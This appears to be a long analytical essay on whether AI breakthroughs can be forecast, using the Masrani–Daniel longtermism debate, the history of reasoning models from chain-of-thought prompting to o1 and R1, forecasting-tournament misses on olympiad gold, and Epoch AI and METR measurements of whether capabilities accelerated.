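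MacIntyre had once argued much more broadly, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences must fail because such explanation needs a type of predictability that human affairs lack. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, warning that it would leave no social science at all. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought the unpredictability had a deeper source, which is that many human events partly consist of how the people involved understand them. A religious revival is a plausible example, since no one could describe it properly without the ideas its members will come to hold. Taylor's point has less force for a score on a mathematics exam, which stays the same however the researchers interpret their work.

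### Naming a gap in AI

Continual learning, Khoja and Hiscott's example, is a current gap of this kind. Developers normally stop updating a model's weights before they release it. The model can use what a user tells it in a conversation, and a program can save notes for it to read next time, but neither changes the weights, so the model doesn't get better at a job through experience the way an employee does.

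It is possible to say quite precisely what a solution would have to do. The model should get better at a task through practice, keep the improvement for months, and not lose older skills in the process, all at a cost that makes it worth using. None of this says how to do it. A forecaster can then add detail step by step:

- Models will go on improving at their work after release.
- They will do so by changing their own weights, rather than by saving better notes.
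- Each change will affect only weights that the older skills don't depend on.
- The training program will find those weights by a stated formula, and change them by another.

Each line is more useful to an engineer than the one before, but it can't be more probable and is usually less so, because it rules out some of the ways the earlier line could come true. The last line, with the formulas written in, would be a proposed invention, and the forecaster could test it instead of waiting. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply fully only to that line, and they barely apply to the first. The first line already gives a planner reason to expect models whose abilities change after the developer has tested them.

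The first line could fail for other reasons. People learn continually, so a physical system can do it, much as birds showed that flight was possible. This doesn't prove that an efficient method exists for today's networks, or indicate what year one might be found.

### Masrani and Daniel on long-range AI forecasts

Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, brought Popper into the debate about AI in December 2020. He was arguing against strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. Many longtermists prioritize AI safety, partly because of forecasts about AI decades from now. In *A case against strong longtermism*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Masrani argued that nobody can make such forecasts, citing Popper's five-step argument. Max Daniel and other readers objected. Masrani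 replied to Daniel at length in 2021 in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, and also quoted MacIntyre's wheel example there.

One reader of the original post offered a counterexample. Before flipping a coin, you can say there is a 50% chance that in a minute you will know it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that you will know something, not what you will know. He compared it to saying that physicists will one day have a theory that unifies quantum mechanics and general relativity, without describing the theory. The reply was that the odds give more information than that, because you would expect to know the result whatever the odds were.

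The reply is correct, but the coin is an easy case because both possible results are known in advance, so the forecaster can divide the probability between them. Nobody has a complete list of future training methods. A forecaster can still reserve some probability for "a method that no one has thought of yet", but it is hard to say how much, because that description implies nothing specific to check against the evidence. The best guide may be how often such methods have turned up before. MacIntyre mentions Machiavelli's similar hope that the influence of luck on human affairs could be measured, but sets it aside.

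Masrani's physics example also conflicts with what he says about AGI. He treats "Physicists will unify the two theories", a forecast of kind, as intelligible, and "Someone will build an AI that can do any job a person can do" has the same form. Yet his 2021 essay gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. That prediction may have been badly supported, but it isn't nonsense, because it has a clear enough meaning and a deadline. By 2071 people will be able to say whether it was right.

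Daniel began his defence with Popper's own exception for predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. He asked why longtermists couldn't be content with those. His example was that if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continued, then by a certain year a certain sum would buy as much computing power as a human brain has.

Popper would not object to that sentence. But its conclusion is about the price of computing power, not what anyone will be able to do with it. Turning computing power into abilities requires a training method, which may not have been invented yet. A conditional forecast also leaves open how likely its condition is, so anyone using it to plan has to estimate that too.

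In his other main argument, Daniel compared AI safety with climate policy, which also has to allow for unpredictable inventions. He thought climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". Another reader answered that researchers can observe climate change now and extrapolate from past data, whereas nobody had yet built human-level AI. Daniel replied that nobody had observed six degrees of global warming either, and that researchers had already seen AI systems fail in ways relevant to the larger risk.

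### Laws and trends

Masrani insisted that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts, because they rest on laws while AI forecasts rest on trends. A law of nature holds everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and climate scientists can rely on carbon dioxide absorbing heat and warmer air holding more water vapour. A trend only records what has happened so far and may not continue. For example, a child who grows a foot a year for two years will not still be growing at that rate at fifty.

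Popper drew the same distinction in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He accepted that trends exist but held that every trend depends on conditions, and he accused historicists of forgetting this. He wrote that they treat a favourite trend as if it would continue unconditionally because they cannot imagine "a change in the conditions of change".

The distinction between laws and trends is sound, and MacIntyre offers a useful way to apply it. He points out that scientists can state where the gas laws fail, which is at very low temperatures and very high pressures. The generalisations of social science have no such stated limits. Calling them "probabilistic" doesn't supply any, because the probabilistic laws of physics define the cases they cover as strictly as other physical laws do. By this standard, the curves that AI researchers fit to computing power and test scores are trends, even though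 researchers call some of them "scaling laws". Researchers can't tell from a curve fitted to one training method where it will bend or whether it applies to the next method.

It is much less clear that climate forecasts entirely escape Popper's argument. A law produces a prediction only when someone adds facts about the starting point and assumes that nothing interferes. This is easy for Halley's Comet, though Masrani notes the assumption that no asteroid hits it on the way. It is harder for the temperature in 2100, which depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which in turn depends on what they invent. Scientists can use physics to estimate how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but an unconditional forecast for 2100 also needs economic and technological trends, so Popper's argument applies to it.

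Masrani's own appendix supports the same conclusion. Drawing on the statistician Nate Silver, he reports a 2008 survey in which 94% of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19% thought computer models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. He concludes that the strongest climate findings are modest ones that follow from physical law. That is fair, but it means climate science contains both secure and insecure forecasts, with many in between. Daniel was therefore right that there is no sharp logical boundary between the two subjects, though Masrani was right that climate scientists have a well-understood physical mechanism connecting the cause they measure to the effect they predict, which AI forecasters lack.

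A difference of degree can still change what a planner should do. Daniel himself was willing to agree that, for planning and allocating resources, the discussion of climate change was "significantly more grounded" than the one about AI safety.

They also disagreed about why two famous forecasts failed. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that growth would end in collapse within a century if nothing changed. Daniel blamed planning around only the parts of the future that seem well defined, while Masrani blamed treating trends as laws. Masrani's diagnosis fits the famine forecast better, since *The Population Bomb*, like Malthus, extrapolated population growth and left out improvements in farming. But it also supports Daniel's practical point, because a planner who ignores unpredictable inventions makes the same mistake.

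The example of the growing child is less helpful for AI than it seems. We know the child will stop growing because we have seen other children grow up, but we have no fully developed AI to compare with. Masrani mocked the belief that GPT-3 was a step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2, yet language models later gained abilities that GPT-3 lacked, so that particular trend did not stop when he wrote. However, part of the later improvement came from reasoning models, and no one could have worked out their training method by extrapolating from GPT-2 and GPT-3.

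Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far ahead to look. Masrani said he objected only to extending trends arbitrarily far, not to all extrapolation. He cited the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who sees no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years out beyond the obvious. Both Masrani and Daniel could accept a two-year forecast of AI test scores. Masrani's complaint about probabilities was similar. In the forum thread he accepted that probabilities over future events can be defined, but objected that longtermists had no data for choosing the right ones. "Once data is in the picture," he wrote, "now we can start to get traction." Some data do exist for new ideas in AI, namely the dates of earlier breakthroughs and past forecasts that people can compare with what happened.

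## Were reasoning models foreseen before they arrived?

Reasoning models are a good case for comparing forecasts with what happened. Researchers had published most of the parts by mid-2023, a few people had written down what they expected, and a large forecasting tournament had included a question about a result that reasoning models later achieved.

### The published parts

In January 2022, researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting. They showed a model a few questions with worked solutions, and it wrote out its own steps before answering a new question. This raised their largest model's score on grade-school word problems from about 18% to 57% without further training.

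Two months later, researchers at Stanford and Google published the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. A model writes out its reasoning for many questions, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the correct answer, train the model on them, and repeat. When the model gets a question wrong, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. DeepSeek later used a similar loop for R1, although in STaR the model was small, its explanations were short, and it learned only from successes.

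For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023, contractors marked about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions as right, wrong or unclear. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these marks. They then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. The reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of a sample of contest problems. More computation again produced better answers, but the researchers did not use the marks to train the model that wrote the solutions.

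Game-playing programs had already shown how much a program could gain from thinking longer. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after o1's release, Brown recalls that AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly. In 2021 Andy Jones found that in Hex, a simpler game, about 15 times more computation during play could replace 10 times more in training. In July 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, surveyed ways to make the same trade-off with language models. That month Brown, who had built poker programs, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make such methods general. He suggested that success might one day lead to language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4.

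So by mid-2023 a well-read outsider could have predicted the kind of advance that was coming. Predicting the method would have been harder, because the literature suggested several. Reward models that score each reasoning step and AlphaGo-style search looked at least as promising as simply rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek later tried the first two while working on R1 and reported that it could not get either to work well at scale.

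### From rumour to release

The first public reports of a prototype came during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), a new model called Q* could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources, and some staff thought it might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. Reuters could not verify this, and the evidence seemed weak, since the problems were at grade-school level and GPT-4 could already solve most problems of that kind. If Q* was significant, it was because of how it solved them, which the report did not explain.

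Commentators tried to work out the method from the name. One popular guess was that it combined Q-learning, an old form of reinforcement learning, with A*, a search procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry project reportedly cracks over 90% of tough math contest problems* suggested that the name might be short for Quiet-STaR, a 2024 successor to STaR. OpenAI has never published the full recipe, so outsiders can't fully check these guesses. But people plainly couldn't work out what the idea was just from knowing that it existed.

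By the following summer, the project had a new code name and more details had leaked. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) drew on an internal document that its reporters had seen in May. A source told Reuters that the method resembled STaR and that how it worked was a closely kept secret even within OpenAI. In August, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that researchers hoped to launch it as early as that autumn. Palazzolo also reported, in *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds*, that OpenAI had demonstrated it to American national security officials over the summer.

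OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It solved about 45% of the mathematics exam, while the full o1, which was still unreleased, scored 74%. Anyone who followed the trade press could have predicted the launch to within a couple of months. But that forecast would have been about a product, and it would have come at least nine months after OpenAI had the idea working in some form.

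The delay was partly due to a lack of money and staff. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* dates the breakthrough to 2023 and describes how researchers had to persuade OpenAI's leaders to give them more people and chips. Brown compares the delay to the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when the idea of making models bigger was already simple and well known but doing it still took a lot of engineering.

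### Two forecasts from before o1

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. In the 2025 entry of its year-by-year story of AI, nobody is excited about bigger models any more, and the new fashion is "making them run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". Kokotajlo used "bureaucracy" to mean several models, or copies of one, that call on each other and check each other's work.

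Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo said the "notes to self" in the essay were basically chain of thought. He had kept asking what the obvious next step would be, given what already existed. He reasoned that once a model predicted text well, developers would train it to generate useful text, and then to generate a lot of it on the way to a better answer. He also said he got somewhat lucky with the exact years.

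The second forecast came three months before o1. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that models had a large "test-time compute overhang", meaning abilities that would appear if they could think for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. At Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute for human thought, a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes of work, and several million equal months.

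Aschenbrenner estimated the effect of more thinking time using the ratio from Hex, where 10^1.2 (about 16) times more thinking had the same effect as 10 times more training. At that ratio, 10,000 times more thinking would match 10^(4/1.2), or about 2,000, times more training. Aschenbrenner rounded this down to 1,000, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He guessed that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to correct its errors, and imagined it writing that something didn't look right and needed checking.

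| Part of the forecast | Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Right: models would run for longer before answering | Right: models would learn to use far more tokens on a problem |
| Content | Partly right: written notes, but with training on games such as Diplomacy; developers mainly used mathematics and coding problems | Right in outline: reinforcement learning that teaches error correction; no recipe |
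| Date | Right to within a year | None for this step, though the essay expected AI "coworkers" by 2027 |
| Effect | Broadly right: working agents in 2025 and useful assistants in 2026, without test scores | Right that the gain would be large; the size was a guess from a board game |

Kokotajlo's forecast is the more impressive one because it came before even the published parts. But the essay made dozens of claims, and some were wrong. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024 and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups. Other people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers now return to this essay because it turned out well. It shows that a forecast of this kind was possible three years ahead, with a rough date, but not that readers in 2021 could have picked it out from the rest.

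Aschenbrenner's forecast is harder to count as foresight. The Q* reports were seven months old when the essay appeared, and Aschenbrenner had recently worked at the company that was building a reasoning model. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) disclosed the former job and listed its sources as public information, personal ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so nobody can now tell how much of the forecast came from reasoning and how much from gossip. Even so, Aschenbrenner allowed that such improvements might go no further than "expert chatbots".

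### The olympiad forecasts

The clearest numbers on what people did not expect come from a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Contestants must solve six problems and prove their answers, with three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. The institute says participants debated and revised their forecasts from June until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Among other things, they forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. The institute's *What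 did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%.

An event with a probability of 2.3% does sometimes happen, and this one happened only narrowly. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, the lowest score that earned gold that year, and a harder set of problems might have delayed the result. But the forecasters also underestimated three other AI results in the same tournament.

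| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four errors are not independent, because someone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed on all of them. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Such a formula could not have helped much with the olympiad, because AI systems had no series of past scores to extend.

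Reasoning models, which nobody had built in October 2022, explain part of the olympiad miss. OpenAI's winning system was a language model that used reinforcement learning and worked on problems for up to about 100 minutes, while models a year earlier had managed only seconds. But forecasters were underestimating progress well before reasoning models arrived. In August 2021, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50%. Participants in the 2022 tournament could have known about that surprise, since it happened as they began. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. All of these changes came before o1. On MMLU, GPT-4o had already reached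 88% without reasoning training, and o1 added only about four points.

Another approach also came close to gold at the olympiad. In July 2024, two months before o1, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learned by reinforcement from the proofs that passed. It took up to three days on some problems. Like reasoning models, it relied on automatic checking and long thinking, but it was a specialised system and people had to translate the problems into Lean for it. Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, treated AlphaProof's result as a high baseline. Traders had reacted sooner. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, comments with the news of DeepMind's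 silver appear to record jumps of 20 and 30 percentage points.

Reasoning training therefore seems to explain how a general language model won gold in 2025. It explains much less of why the 2022 forecasts were so low, because a specialised system had nearly reached gold in 2024. Domain experts gave the correct outcome almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, and people who updated in July 2024 did much better than either group had in 2022. So *If Anyone Builds It* goes further than the evidence when it uses the 2.3% figure to argue that nobody can say when a breakthrough will come.

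Even the people who built a reasoning model did not find the next step obvious. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei recalls thinking in his first week at OpenAI that gold at the 2025 IMO was really unlikely. About two months before the contest, Brown offered a colleague a bet on whether the team would succeed. The colleague thought two-to-one odds against success were generous, which implies a probability below one in three. A proof has no single final answer for a computer to compare, so the team needed a newer technique for tasks that are hard to check. Wei says the ideas had started coming together only about six months earlier. A core group of three people then did the final work in two months.

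### A secret, or something nobody knew?

From late 2023, the main obstacle to predicting o1 was secrecy. In the last year or so before its release, people at OpenAI had the idea but weren't talking about it, so a forecaster with better sources would have seen reasoning models coming. Popper's argument doesn't apply to that period, because it has no bearing on a discovery that someone has already made.

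This is much less true of the years before. Brown told Sequoia that the team believed something in this direction would work, but that "the actual path to get here was never clear" and that much of the research failed. Lightman had less confidence, though he had worked on mathematical reasoning for most of his time at the company. Ilge Akkaya, another member of the team, had first expected robotics to be the way forward. OpenAI's leaders had backed more than one direction with conviction, so their conviction about this one was poor evidence that it would succeed.

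Lightman changed his mind after a training run. A model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the specialised systems the team had built. When he read its reasoning, he found places where it had stopped and written that it had made a mistake and should step back. He had waited a long time to see this, and had come to doubt that a model that only predicts the next token would ever do it. The team had often discussed how to produce such behaviour deliberately. It emerged without a special mechanism when they let the model think for longer, which they first did only as a baseline for comparison.

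These are recollections by people who succeeded, given in an interview with a firm that OpenAI's chief executive had once pitched to. Successful researchers may exaggerate their early faith or their surprise. But Lightman and Akkaya were admitting to doubts about a project that had just made them famous, which makes their accounts easier to believe. Lightman's own paper from May 2023 also fits their accounts, since it was still about paying people to mark individual steps.

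There was also a technical reason why nobody could have been sure earlier. This kind of training needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve the problem in about 1 attempt in 87. If it makes 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, it has a 17% chance of succeeding at least once. At 90% per step, the chance rises to 87%. The same method can therefore fail on one generation of pretrained models and work on the next. A forecaster who understood this could have watched for models to become reliable enough, but would still have needed an experiment to find out how much the training could then improve them.

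DeepSeek had run a small version of that experiment. In February 2024 it introduced the group-scoring algorithm that it later used for R1, and applied it to a model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on contest mathematics rose from about 47% to 52%. The gain was useful, but the paper did not show that a much larger model, rewarded for correct answers and allowed to write at length, would start to check its own work and improve its score several-fold on a harder exam.

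This kind of advance was predictable by 2022 or 2023, and the idea existed as a conjecture in several places. Nobody knew that it worked at scale until OpenAI's experiments in 2023, and the result then stayed private for about a year. The tournament's participants made their forecasts before those experiments, so even access to the labs' private research would not have given them the result.

### How quickly rivals followed

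OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought in o1, partly for competitive reasons, but other companies could see from its graphs of o1's steady gains that the direction was worth a lot of money. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, Google released one in December, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of the method. Anthropic followed in February. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that reasoning then spread to these three rivals within a few months.

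Aschenbrenner had expected the opposite. His June 2024 essay predicted that, because companies no longer published their main ideas, their methods would diverge and open models would find it much harder to compete. In October 2024, the annual State of AI Report instead predicted that an open alternative would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts R1 as fulfilling this prediction because R1 scored higher than o1 on two mathematics tests and one programming test, though by less than a percentage point on each. The report now rates this the most difficult of its 33 correct predictions, out of 69 graded. The prediction had the advantage of being made after September, when o1 showed that the idea worked.

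The speed of the response is some evidence that rivals had mainly lacked proof that the method worked, and that it was comparatively easy to find once they knew to look for it. But they could also build on earlier work, since DeepSeek already had its algorithm and Google DeepMind had been combining reinforcement learning with long searches since AlphaGo. With several laboratories this close, one of them would probably have released a reasoning model within a year or two even if OpenAI had given up. That would make the approximate period easier to forecast than the month, which depended on when one company chose to spend the money and announce the result.

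## How large a jump did reasoning models cause?

On the mathematics exam that OpenAI used to introduce o1, scores jumped from 12% to 74%. But one exam is a poor measure of AI as a whole. Reasoning training works especially well in mathematics, and an exam stops being informative within a few years as scores approach 100%. To find out whether reasoning models changed the general pace of progress, researchers need a scale that covers many tests and a longer period. Two such scales are well known.

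### Two yardsticks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number for each model. This is harder than taking an average, because most models have taken only a minority of the tests. Epoch AI therefore estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the equation behind it:

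expected score = σ(steepness × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It converts −1 to 27%, 0 to 50% and 2 to 88%. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model that scores 88% is therefore three units more able than one that scores 27%. Epoch AI finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. Because the units are arbitrary, it sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

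The other measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks that take from seconds to many hours, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the METR results that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, o1-preview 22 minutes in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 5 hours in November 2025. These figures are how long the tasks take a person, and the tasks are tidier than most real work, so a 5-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a programmer for 5 hours.

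### Did progress speed up?

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in the most recent data. The faster pace continued. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 3.7 times in 14 months, or about once every four months.

Epoch AI tested whether the rate of progress on its index had changed, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It took the 17 that had set a new record and fitted a straight line to their scores. Then it fitted two lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The lines fitted best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

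A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also used two standard measures that penalise extra adjustable numbers. The bent line still scored better on both. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. The size of the change is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace. The same method applied to METR's horizons gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

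Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend at some date, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To choose between them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its forecast error over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated.

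On three of the four measures in the study, the separate lines fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves fit nearly as well, and a curve that steepens continuously doesn't require a new idea at any particular date.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, but also notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that did show a speed-up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other subjects may have been slower.

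In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the separate lines for its index. The record had risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The initial jump can be estimated from the gap between the lines on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. The reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

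The faster pace of improvement has since mattered more than the initial jump. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5. If non-reasoning models had kept improving at their old pace, the best would have scored about 144. The difference equals almost three years of progress at that pace. This probably overstates the effect of the invention, because without it developers would have used the same computing power for something else, such as pretraining.

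Scores on a single hard benchmark can rise much more abruptly. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, and no model could solve more than 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI announced that its next reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25%. When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, it solved only about 10%, which was still a fivefold rise in five months. OpenAI's higher score came from a different version with more computing power.

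By November 2026 the index was above the faster line too. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. The line from September had projected 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Some of the six-point gap may come from recalculation, since each new test result can shift every model's score. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 in November. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in the same piece to 166 by late October in Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*. A record on the index also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

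### What a faster pace does to a forecast

Suppose a developer decides that a model 30 points above today's best would need much stronger safeguards. If the best score rises 8 points a year, the developer has 3.75 years to prepare them, compared with 2 years if it rises 15 points a year.

In April 2024 the best model on the index was GPT-4 Turbo, with 127.6 points. A forecaster who expected gains of 8 points a year would have predicted the top score to rise 30 points by January 2028. GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level in March 2026, 22 months early. A forecast of 15 points a year would have been right to within a few weeks, but nobody in April 2024 had the data to support it.

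Forecasting from the faster pace is also risky, because that pace may not last. If progress continued at 15 points a year for one more year and then fell back to 8, the next 30 points would take almost three years. To judge whether the faster pace will last, a forecaster needs to know what caused the speed-up.

### Were reasoning models the cause?

The dates seem to count against reasoning models as the cause of the bend. The index bent in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, and the 90% interval for that date ends on 19 August, still before the release. But METR's time horizons bent in October, just after the release.

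However, the method tends to give a date that is too early, because Epoch AI required its two lines to meet. If scores jump on a certain day and then climb faster, two joined lines can only follow them by bending before the jump. The separate lines from September 2026 illustrate this. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models to measure. We should therefore expect an early bend even if o1 caused the whole change.

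The scores of non-reasoning models are a better reason for doubt. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models in March 2023, and for a year no model beat it by much. Without GPT-4, the trend for the other nine non-reasoning models, from February 2024 to February 2025, is about 11 points a year instead of 6. By that comparison, reasoning models raised the pace only from 11 to 14 points a year. Leaving out GPT-4 is also selective, because the trend then starts at the end of a lull. But it shows that models without reasoning training were improving quickly in the first half of 2024.

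Outsiders can't tell exactly why. Developers may have been using cleaner data or some reinforcement learning on code before they trained models to reason at length. Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

Lewis raises a different possibility, that the bend comes partly from the benchmarks themselves. Most of the many new benchmarks released from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If a general index includes more and more tests of what reasoning models do best, it will overstate their gains in general ability. Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, which fits this explanation, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

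METR's tasks could produce a similar bend. The shortest are single actions, while the longer ones need many actions in a row. If a model's reliability on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of ten rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration once models move on from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis points out that the bend comes roughly where one set of tasks ends and the other begins.

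So the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems, since both may have the same flaw. WeirdML's lack of a bend fits Lewis's explanation as well as Epoch AI's, so it doesn't show which is right. But the flaw hardly matters for some purposes, such as judging whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack. That depends on success on the whole chain of steps, which did rise faster.

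Reasoning models probably caused a substantial part of the speed-up, at least in mathematics and programming. The jump on fixed tests such as OpenAI's exam is too large for a change in the mix of benchmarks to explain. But the increase from 6 points a year to 14 does not measure the effect of reasoning models alone.

### A cheap method that developers can scale only once

The speed-up may have been a one-off, even if reasoning training caused it. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that developers had gained so much because they started with so little reinforcement learning.

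Ord starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times more computing power for each answer, accuracy on the mathematics exam rose from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more of it. That is a poor return, but developers could scale up at first because the first reasoning models needed so little. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning for o1 used only about 1% as much computing power as pretraining. Using ten times as much for o3 would have brought a large improvement while raising the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the computing power used for pretraining.

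Scaling up reinforcement learning stops being cheap once a company spends as much on it as on pretraining. If each costs 1 unit, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, and each one after that raises the total nearly tenfold. Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a million times while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would cost about a million times as much. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase, after which most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model.

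Progress did not slow in the next year. Between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on the index rose by 12 points in eight months, or 18 a year. Ord's arithmetic could still be right, because developers may have found their gains elsewhere, for instance in larger pretrained models or longer reasoning. But a forecaster who correctly saw that the gains from one method were running out could still have been wrong about the trend. If Ord is right about the costs, the faster pace can continue only with much more spending or with further inventions.

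### Sudden or gradual?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks reasoning models were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of their time, but he also calls them "very continuous". OpenAI had a prototype in November 2023, long before o1. Greenblatt expects most inventions to develop this way, with a first version that works badly and adds a little to existing methods, and later versions that add more. Companies also try new methods at small scale first, which smooths progress further. But they do their largest training runs only occasionally, so several improvements can arrive together.

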